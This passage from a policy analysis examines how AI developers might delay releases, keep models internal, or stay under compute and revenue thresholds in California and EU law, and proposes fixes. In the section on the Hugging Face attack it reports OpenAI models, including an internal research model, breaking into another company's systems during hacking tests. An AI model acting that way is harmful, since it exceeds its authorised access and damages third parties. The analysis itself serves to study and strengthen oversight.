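OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners, each of which officials had to approve, The Next Web (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. General release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

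The request probably caused most of the 13-day delay. OpenAI wrote that it believed in broad access and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. However, it also described the phased release as its own precaution and used the preview to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. But talks with officials before 26 June could also have delayed the preview itself.

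In its announcement, OpenAI didn't mention any limit on its own staff's use of the model or give the date they started using it. If staff could use the model throughout the preview, the preview widened the gap between internal and public access by up to 13 days.

#### What the companies did when the restrictions ended

Anthropic restored Fable the day after the controls ended, and OpenAI started its general release when officials approved it. Either company would have had a good excuse to wait longer if it had wanted to keep its best model to itself. These cases support the claim that government action can delay releases, and are evidence against the idea that the two companies were looking for reasons to withhold these models.

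The restrictions may have affected some rivals less. SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, a day before Sol became generally available. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk calling it "an Opus-class model". Anthropic's Opus models are less powerful than Mythos, so officials may have been less worried about Grok 4.5. Outsiders cannot easily check how officials choose which models to review, because the White House had not published its testing framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

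### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is evidence for the coverage claim. It reveals little about why companies keep models in-house.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses in public products to prevent dangerous hacking, according to the state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI first named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" as involved. It later clarified that it had not intended to release any of the models that exploited Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported. In its technical report, OpenAI then attributed the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to an internal-only research model.

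The law treats "pre-release" and "internal-only" models differently. A company must eventually publish a report on a pre-release model, though the report may come months after an attack, but it never has to publish one on a model it keeps for research. Outsiders have to rely on the company to say which kind a model is, and the company can change its plans. If OpenAI built this model purely for research, as it says, no release rule caused the company to hold it back.

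The attorneys general said OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its "products" posed an imminent risk to their states, although customers could not buy the research model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI itself later argued that rules such as California's should go beyond reporting.

### Missing documents and disputed labels

Companies that were not ready to publish safety documents have generally released the model anyway. In March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and published its safety documents later. Google said it used experimental releases to gather feedback before a full launch. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

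Both explanations are plausible. A company may change an experimental model before its full launch, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. But the labels also saved the companies work at a busy time, and outsiders could use both models while the documents were missing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details.

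No law required these documents at the time, so the companies were not avoiding a legal trigger. California's law now makes both labels less useful, because letting outsiders use an experimental model generally counts as deployment, and whether a model is a "frontier" one depends on its training compute, not on how it compares with the company's other models.

#### xAI's new paperwork

xAI provides the best evidence that California's law changed what a company published. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company broke its August 2025 safety policy almost immediately, with a model called Grok Code Fast 1. The policy set a limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty, and the model scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the risk was low because the model was for coding and had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4.

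On 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, xAI updated its safety framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with the law and cites the relevant section. The date and the citation make the law the most likely reason for the December version. Criticism of Grok 4 may also have pushed the company to improve its documents, and its August policy came before the governor signed the law.

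xAI has since published model cards, though perhaps not always on time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has the date 7 April, but the company was already selling a beta version through its API, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* describes. California requires a report no later than deployment and makes no exception for betas. If the law covers Grok 4.20 and this was its first report, xAI published it late. If it replaced an earlier one, there may have been no breach.

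It is also unclear whether SpaceXAI complied when it released Grok 4.5. Forkast reported that the model launched without a model card, but SpaceXAI did publish a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, so the answer depends on when the card appeared. Even if both cards were late, the company did not delay releasing its models.

#### The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as "High" risk for hacking under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so leaving out a required safeguard could be illegal.

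In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

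If fear of the new law delayed releases, it would probably have delayed this one. OpenAI could have waited while it rewrote the framework or added the safeguards, but it released the model while competing with Anthropic over coding tools, and explained its reading of the framework in the launch documents. It may have been confident that it was complying, or it may have thought the penalty was small compared with the sales.

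The dispute may still discourage companies from applying higher risk labels as a precaution. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but was applying the label to be cautious. Doing so exposed the company to a legal complaint. The next time a result is uncertain, a company might choose the lower label or write a framework that promises less. Either response would be strategic avoidance, but neither would change the release date.

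### Models withheld from Europe

Releases in Europe provide a much larger sample. GovAI studied them and attributed most delays to regulation, chiefly data protection law. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding roughly 26% of its models in the EU, compared with about 15% in the UK. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models. In nine cases, the main cause was a problem such as scarce computing power, poor language support or an unfinished product, rather than regulation.

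John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider such delays when designing AI rules. Still, the findings are mildly reassuring about the AI Act. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies delayed or withheld none of their public releases in the EU or UK. The Act's duties on general-purpose models already applied by then, though companies may respond more strongly now that the EU can enforce them.

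Different products built on the same model can also launch at different times. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became available to European and American developers through the API on the same day, but Europeans waited 71 days for the web app. A rule about the dangers of the model itself would probably have delayed both, so the obstacle was more likely something about the consumer app, such as how it handled personal data.

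News reports often blame European rules for delays to AI products as well as models. Fortune (2025) gave as examples OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Companies that want looser rules benefit from this explanation, so their accounts need checking. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 SpaceXAI told EU users to expect Grok 4.5 in the middle of the month, about a week after its launch elsewhere. Legal checks or a shortage of servers could explain a delay of that length.

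These cases show that rules can change release dates, but the companies gave up much less than they would have by withholding a model from everyone. A company that skips Europe keeps its American customers, and American researchers and journalists can still examine the model. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether companies would withhold a model from every market.

### The missing records

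No company is known to have withheld a model purely to avoid a report, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders would probably never have heard of it. They learned about OpenAI's research model because it attacked another company, and they won't learn about most internal models that way.

The time that outside testers spend with a model before release is the minimum time the model existed before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists such periods, which were collected with the help of an AI model. The list includes only disclosed testing periods, so it may not be typical, and it cannot include models that never reached outside testers or the public.

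California may already have better evidence in the confidential summaries that large developers send it about the risks of using their models internally. An early version of the bill would have required companies to publish risk assessments of internal models, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California State Assembly analysis. If the summaries name models and give dates, officials could compare them with public releases to see which models never came out, though they wouldn't know why without access to the companies' internal discussions.

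## Compute and revenue thresholds: how they can be avoided and how they can be hardened

A developer can also release everything it builds and stay outside these laws if its training compute or revenue stays below their thresholds. In California, New York and Illinois, the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $500 million a year. In the EU, the heaviest duties on general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations. The compute thresholds are less precise than they look, because the total depends on what the company includes.

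### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters.

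Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is 4% below the American threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 and the model would be covered.

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them for each token, and only that fraction counts. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold too. An outsider who knew only the model's full size would overestimate the total tenfold.

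The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept a calculation from hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. If 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, run for 112 days at 40% of top speed, the total is again about 9.6 × 10^25. At 45% it is 1.08 × 10^26. A company can measure this percentage, but outsiders have to guess it.

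Under the guidelines, a developer may use any method it judges accurate to within 30%. Suppose a company estimates 1.2 × 10^25 operations from its chip records and 9.5 × 10^24 from the formula. The first estimate is 26% higher than the second, so the company could argue that the second is accurate enough and that its model falls below the EU threshold. The company would choose the assumptions behind its estimate, though it would have to document them.

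### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all computing that contributes to a model's abilities. The guidelines make several exceptions:

| Computing work | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
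| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger model whose answers teach this one | No |
| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research that helps only through lessons people learn from it | No |

Under the exception for public data, a company slightly over the threshold could publish the synthetic data it generated and subtract the computing used to generate it from its total, although rivals could then train on the same data.

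The exception for research may also become outdated. It covers experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and the Commission has not explained how to count experiments that AI agents run and learn from. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the law should still apply if a covered model designs a more efficient successor and the company trains that successor with compute below the threshold. They also ask how to count a training run that fails and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release. Lawmakers can settle such questions, though different states may settle them differently. Until they are settled, a company can choose the answer that suits it.

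### Getting more from less training

A developer can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering, and its results improve when it has more time to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside California's vetoed SB 1047, though it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

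Extra thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. Suppose a developer saves 10^25 operations in training, but each answer needs 500 more tokens of thinking. With 1 trillion parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, that is 10^15 extra operations per answer, which would cancel the saving after 10 billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number in weeks. A model that only a few thousand staff use would take far longer, so this approach suits internal models better than public ones. But OpenAI had a good commercial reason to build o1 whatever the law said, so its existence supports the coverage claim but not the incentive claim.

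Distillation creates a bigger gap. Suppose a company trains a "teacher" with 5 × 10^25 operations and keeps it in-house. It uses 2 × 10^24 operations to generate private data with the teacher and 6 × 10^24 to train a smaller "student", which it sells. The student's total is 8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, because the teacher's training doesn't count.

The Commission might still treat the teacher and the student as one model. Its guidelines mention distillation as a reason to define "model" broadly, and whatever a provider develops from one large training run remains the same model. The company could argue that the student had a large training run of its own. If that argument succeeded, and the teacher's internal use did not count as placement on the market, the company would not have to submit a Model Report to the AI Office for either.

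California's law has a similar gap. A student model trained with less than 10^26 operations would need a public report only if it counted as a substantially modified version of the teacher, and the public would get no report on the teacher while the company kept it internal. A company can therefore keep its strongest model out of public view and still sell the student. Companies already have commercial reasons to do this, so doing it would not by itself prove that a company was avoiding the rules.

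### The EU's one-third rule

Many companies build products by further training someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible for the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A relative threshold makes some sense because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. The one-third figure is indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks.

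The rule leaves room for a lot of further training. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, another company can add up to 2 × 10^25 before it passes the one-third mark. A model trained from scratch with that much computing would be well over the threshold for systemic risk.

A company could also make far-reaching changes to another developer's model while staying within the one-third limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that post-training, which follows a model's first, general stage of training, takes 10% to 20% of its total compute. Post-training includes the reinforcement learning that made models like o1 much better at reasoning. A company that redid all of the post-training, using as much compute as the original developer used for that stage, would remain below one third.

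If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original total, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the example, learning the true total would raise the company's limit sixfold.

Several companies could also divide the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.6 × 10^24. The total, 1.06 × 10^25, is above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the original model is below it and the addition is less than a third of the original's compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not settle whether one company's successive modifications add up, so the second company might be able to make further additions of this size. The arrangement works only if the companies are independent, because work done on the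 original developer's behalf counts as the developer's own.

Drafts of the guidelines applied the one-third test to original developers as well, according to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*. In the final version, a developer that keeps working on its own model creates a new one only if it starts another large training run. This prevents the developer from splitting one model's training compute across several models. But models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Clifford Chance thinks a developer could argue that an old model keeps this grace period however much it changes. For a few more months, some developers therefore have a reason to extend an old model instead of training a new one.

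### Avoiding a revenue test

California's $500 million test adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. Suppose a developer earns $400 million from selling access to its models and $200 million from a coding app. If it sold most of the app business to new owners, the app's $200 million would no longer count. But if the app business then paid the developer $120 million a year for access to its models, the developer's revenue would be $520 million and it would still count as large.

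Timing is easier to adjust. Because the test uses the previous calendar year, a developer with $490 million in revenue in early December could delay $20 million of one-off licence sales until January and postpone the extra duties by a year. A fast-growing company can get a delay without trying to. If it first passes $500 million in February 2027, it will not count as large until January 2028, even if it has earned several billion dollars by then.

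The common-control rule also treats similar laboratories differently. A laboratory with no sales counts as large if Google owns it, but not if it is independent and relies on investors' money. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using annual spending on computing or AI research and development instead, as part of a wider proposal to regulate whole companies. That would cover the independent laboratory, but companies would then have a reason to classify research spending as something else.

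### Who would bother

These methods don't help the leading companies with their main models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $500 million roughly every three days. A company competing to build the best model would also fall behind if it stopped training at a level of compute its rivals passed years ago.

Avoiding a compute threshold makes more sense for a developer that would only just cross it. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations can get down to the EU threshold of 10^25 by cutting its training compute by about 9%, which would hardly affect the model's quality. One planning to use 5 × 10^25 would have to cut 80%.

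Once covered by the rules, smaller companies also face larger maximum fines relative to their turnover. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 million in turnover, the maximum is 30% of annual turnover.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025). This is evidence that firms near the threshold care whether they are covered, but lobbying to raise it is a different response from training a smaller model to stay below it.

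Companies that modify other developers' models can stay below the compute threshold most easily, because most never approach one third of the original model's training compute. Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to make a company responsible for a model with systemic risk. If none of these companies was near the threshold, the rule can hardly have changed their behaviour.

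### Looking for bunching

No published study appears to have tested whether AI models cluster below a compute threshold, and the available counts are too rough to show it. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, the EU's rough test for a general-purpose model, and another 126 that might have been above it. Researchers can't detect a cluster just below the threshold if they can't tell which side of it more than a third of the candidates are on.

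Fewer models are near the higher thresholds. According to Clifford Chance, the EU's Code of Practice assumes that only 5 to 15 companies will have duties for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). That would be enough to look for a pattern if the compute totals were accurate. But if outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that used 9.5 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere from about 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25, and errors that large would hide any cluster.

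The Commission has better numbers, because a company that expects a model to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold must report the model's total compute to two significant figures. Companies below the threshold report nothing, so the Commission could notice a lack of models just above it but not a cluster just below it.

### How much avoidance to accept

Lawmakers could remove the compute threshold and cover everyone, but a university or start-up would then bear the same compliance costs as Google. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models this choice with firms that differ in efficiency and do some harm with each unit they produce. A rule makes each unit less harmful but costs money to follow, and firms below a certain output are exempt. In the model, the most efficient firms stay large and comply, some firms in the middle cut their output to the exempt level, and the least efficient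 would produce less than that even without the rule.

A firm that shrinks to avoid regulation may do more or less harm than if it had complied. Suppose a firm would produce 100 units if it complied, each causing $1 of harm, for a total of $100. If it shrinks to an exempt level of 60 units and each unregulated unit causes $1.50 of harm, the total falls to $90. If each causes $3, the total rises to $180. The firm considers only its own profit, so whether it shrinks or complies, the other choice may have been better for society.

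Kaplow finds that higher compliance costs do not always justify exempting more firms. A firm that is just willing to shrink to qualify for the exemption saves as much in compliance costs as it loses in other profit. Those amounts cancel out, so raising the exemption threshold slightly affects social welfare through the change in harm and the extra output of firms already at the threshold. In some cases, it is best to exempt no firms, however high the compliance costs.

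For AI, this means avoidance is least worrying when it makes a model weaker. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^25 has a slightly less capable model and no extra duties, which may be an acceptable tradeoff for leaving small developers alone. A developer that gets the same ability from a hidden teacher model, or by leaving operations out of its total, avoids the duties without reducing the danger. Kaplow's model doesn't cover this kind of avoidance, because in it the government can see each firm's output.

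### Making the thresholds harder to avoid

#### Counting teachers and earlier work

Lawmakers could add a teacher's training compute to its student's total. In the distillation example, the student would then count as 5.8 × 10^25 operations instead of 8 × 10^24. But the rule would also cover a tiny phone model distilled from the same teacher, even if that model could do very little. The rule would need an exception for weak students, and someone would have to test which students qualify.

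Developers also can't count compute they don't know about. A start-up that buys answers from a rival's model can't see how much compute the rival used for training, and ordinary web text now contains a lot of AI writing. A more practical rule would count only the compute used to train teacher models that the developer or its affiliates control. That would cover a company that sells a student model while hiding the teacher, but would miss copying between companies.

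The Commission could add up all the compute one company uses to modify a model over, say, two years. This would require little beyond record-keeping. To stop several companies from splitting the work to stay under the threshold, the Commission would also have to combine their totals, and the last company to modify the model might then become responsible for work it knew little about.

#### Grouping companies

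Governments could apply California's common-control rule to compute as well as revenue, so that sister companies could not stay under the threshold by each training part of a model. They could also combine the compute of companies that train a model under a joint plan, even without common owners. This would catch more artificial splits, but ordinary research partnerships would need legal advice, and unrelated start-ups could be treated as a single group because they share an investor.

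#### Averages and slow exit

Averaging revenue over three years would reduce the benefit of delaying sales from December to January, but it would also delay coverage of the fastest-growing companies. A developer with revenues of zero, $100 million and $1.2 billion in three successive years has an average of $433 million, so it would not count as large even after a year in which it earned more than twice the limit.

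A slow-exit rule would avoid this problem by covering a company after one year above $500 million and keeping it covered until it had spent three years below. A company that had already crossed the threshold could then no longer escape the rules by moving a few sales. However, crossing for the first time would bring at least three years of duties, so a small developer at $490 million would have more reason to delay those December sales.

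Neither method works for a single model's training compute, because that is a running total that never falls. A government could apply both methods to a company's total training compute for a year.

#### Smaller steps

Suppose passing 10^25 operations adds €5 million in compliance costs, and a model slightly above that threshold would bring in an extra €3 million. The developer would stay below the threshold. If the law instead added €1 million in compliance costs at each of five compute levels, the developer would cross the next one.

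The EU already has two levels of duties, with documentation for general-purpose models and heavier requirements for those with systemic risk. It also treats small companies more lightly, and the European Commission proposed extending this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, through simpler technical documents and special consideration when setting penalties. The EU has since adopted the extension, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A growing company now keeps these concessions for longer, but still loses them when it outgrows the small mid-cap category.

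More steps mean more thresholds to check, and companies may cluster at each one, as American banks did when regulators divided up the $50 billion threshold. Kaplow's work also suggests keeping duties below the main threshold light. When some firms comply and others cluster at the exemption, Kaplow finds that a tax on exempt firms should usually be lower than the harm they do, because a higher tax would push too many of them to expand. Heavy duties on small developers could similarly lead some to decide they might as well build something bigger.

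#### Judging what a model can do

Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the EU's one-dimensional thresholds for departing from technologically neutral law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, still considers compute the best available measure before a model is in use. It recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but accepts that the link between compute and ability has weakened.

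One way to follow that advice is to set a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Developers would find it harder to stay just below it, but also harder to plan, because whether the rule covered them would depend on confidential information about their rivals' training runs.

The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could catch a powerful model trained on another model's outputs, or one that reasons at length before answering. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must keep complying while the Commission decides.

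This discretion requires an expert regulator. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues, in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, find that letting officials grant exemptions can benefit society, but their favourable results assume an unconstrained, fully informed and benevolent regulator. The Commission is short of people to gather the information it needs, as its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission also prioritised a review of the compute threshold and put off further work on criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

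Designation also comes late, because duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, and by then the model may have been in use for months. Designation helps least when a company doesn't release the model, because officials may not know about it.

#### Clauses against artificial arrangements

Tax laws often let officials ignore an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could similarly let regulators ignore the split when a company divides a training run between two firms that have no other reason to cooperate. But purpose is hard to prove. A developer that distils a model can truthfully say that customers want something cheaper, and one that uses more compute to generate each answer can point to better results. A rule like this would probably deter crude splitting but leave the most important gaps open. A broad version would also make honest developers unsure whether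 the law covers them.

#### Checking the numbers

All these remedies depend on accurate totals. Erben and colleagues note that cloud providers could help verify how much computing power a developer uses without seeing the developer's trade secrets. In the hardware example, 25,000 chips running for 112 days would appear on a cloud provider's bill as about 67 million chip-hours. If the developer declared only 5 × 10^25 operations, that would imply its chips had run at about 21% of top speed instead of 40%, and an inspector could ask the developer to explain the difference.

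The developer might answer that half the chip hours went to customers or failed experiments. A cloud bill records how long the chips ran but usually not what they were doing, so an inspector would also need the developer's own logs. Developers that own their data centres have no such bill, so an inspector would need access to their machines or chip records, which would put trade secrets at greater risk.

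Erben and colleagues also discuss monitoring large computing clusters, comparing the results of the two estimation methods, and protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be the cheapest check on how a company classified its chip-hours, because the engineers who ran the jobs know what the jobs were for. But California's narrow whistleblower protection may not cover an engineer who knows that a compute total is false.

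## Where else the trigger could be placed

Thresholds determine which developers a law covers, but lawmakers also have to decide when a covered developer must act. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may well make the public safer. But if release were the law's only trigger, the pause would also postpone the company's duty to report on those models, even if staff kept using them.

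### Reports at fixed dates

A law could instead require a developer to publish a risk report every three months on whatever models it has. Releasing a model would change the contents of the next report but would not require an extra one, so the developer would not avoid any reporting by holding the model back.

The report could include any unreleased model that is much more capable than the company's public ones, once staff have used it for longer than a set period. Lawmakers could limit this to models above a certain level of ability, which would exempt harmless experiments. They could also let the company wait a few months before disclosing the model, so that rivals don't learn about its next product.

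If reports are due on fixed dates, staff can use a new model for weeks before the next report. Until then, outsiders have to judge it by what the company disclosed about an older model. A company can allow for this by building safeguards strong enough for the models it expects to have in six months. But if progress speeds up a lot, the reports have to come more often.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that developers publish a report every six months. Each report would cover every model the developer serves to outsiders and "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally". An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were appropriate. The public would learn more about internal models from these reports than from the confidential summaries that state laws require.

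Anthropic's framework would require a system card only when a developer puts a sufficiently capable or less protected model on general release. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would not require one, although it probably counts as deployment under California's law. The next six-monthly report would have to cover the model, but it might not be due for months.

A company could most easily avoid disclosing an internal model by deciding that it isn't "substantially riskier". Under a rule based on length of use, it could also replace the model with a slightly different version every few weeks, so that no version reached the limit. Counting the time for a whole family of models would prevent this. The report should also cover every model used during the period, not just those in use on its last day, or companies could make temporary adjustments like those banks make.

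### Covering the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. The rules could then cover activities that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting secret training methods or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, likewise recommends reviewing developers in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), because a system's abilities come from a combination of models, the software around them and computing power.

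Americans for Responsible Innovation's later plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

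California's revenue test can miss a rich laboratory that sells nothing, while the advocacy group's test and Anthropic's could both cover it. But if the laboratory spent $600 million a year on research, including $150 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the advocacy group's test would cover it and Anthropic's would not.

Companies could respond to a spending test by moving research to an independent partner whose spending is below the threshold and licensing the results. Moving a team abroad would not help them avoid the test if the law counted the whole group's worldwide spending, though officials would find foreign records harder to check.

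Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if developers manipulate their compute totals, regulators will have to audit their training practices, which would burden both sides without making anyone safer. Spending is easier to verify because accountants already check it. But a spending test determines only which companies the law covers. Once a company is covered, some duties, such as protecting model weights, can apply all the time, but a duty to assess or report on a model still needs a date or an event to trigger it.

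### When staff start using a model

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. The first would require companies to complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model", as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. This goes further than Anthropic's June proposal, which tied most reporting to fixed dates and general release.

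Americans for Responsible Innovation would define deployment to include internal use, so the same safety standards would apply to a model no matter who was using it. The public would still learn less than officials would about an internal model, because developers would have to publish a model's evaluation results only when they released it.

If a company must do the same assessment for internal use as for release, it can't avoid the work by keeping the model in-house. But it could call the internal use testing, for example by letting 50 engineers write product code with a new model for two months and describing this as an evaluation. annawang would allow only safety testing, rather than testing in general, before the required checks are complete. Lawmakers could also treat a model as in use once its output goes into a product or the training of another model. An inspector could check this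 against the company's records of code changes and training data.

Many small updates could also defeat the rule. Suppose a company must reassess its model when it improves by three points, and the model improves by one point each month. If the law compares each version with the previous one, the company never has to reassess, whereas comparing each version with the last one assessed would require a new assessment at the third update. annawang uses a similar test, in which a model family becomes covered once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its checks.

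A law that applied only where staff used a model would give companies a reason to start using the model in a foreign office. Applying the duty to the developer, wherever its staff are, would weaken that incentive.

#### Blocking internal use as well as release

Anthropic's June framework offers several options for stopping unsafe models. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, if its evaluator lacked independence or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could limit the agency to the listed violations and require it to go to court. The framework does not specify whether a ban on deployment would stop internal use.

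In November, Amodei said explicitly that the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. If officials can block only sales, a company that expects a refusal might as well keep the model for its staff and never apply. The company would gain much less from hiding the model if officials could also block internal use, provided they knew the model existed.

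Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting senior officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Legal liability does not depend on release either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should preserve this liability and that liability alone is not enough.

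### When training starts

A duty that begins with internal use can still start too late, as it would have for the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's first principle would therefore also require an assessment when training begins.

At that point there is no finished model to test, but the company can assess its security, what its previous model could do, and what it expects from the new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. An assessment on the first day would miss these properties, so the company would need to repeat its tests during training to catch them.

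If training a new model triggered the duty, a company could avoid it by continuing to train an old one. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring another assessment after a set amount of additional compute. They would also have to exempt small experiments, because researchers train many models that nobody ever uses. Even then, if only one large training run in five produced a useful model, the company would write five assessments for each model it used, compared with one if internal use triggered the duty.

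Postponing the start of training may do little to slow progress. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training (the first, general stage of training) for its next model until at least January 2027. Lifland estimates that a six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime.

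Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Under a cap, no one would have to decide when a new model begins, but companies would have a reason to label research computing as customer service or product work.

### Making companies wait

Amodei's fourth principle is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

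The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI helps build better AI, but it could also encourage earlier release. In the economic example, keeping the model exclusive was worth $400 million in the first month and selling it was worth $300 million, so the company held it back. If half of the $400 million came from using the model to build its successor, banning that use during the wait would reduce the value of exclusivity to $200 million, and the company would do better to sell immediately. A company that mainly feared copying would still hold its model back.

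#### How much a wait would slow research

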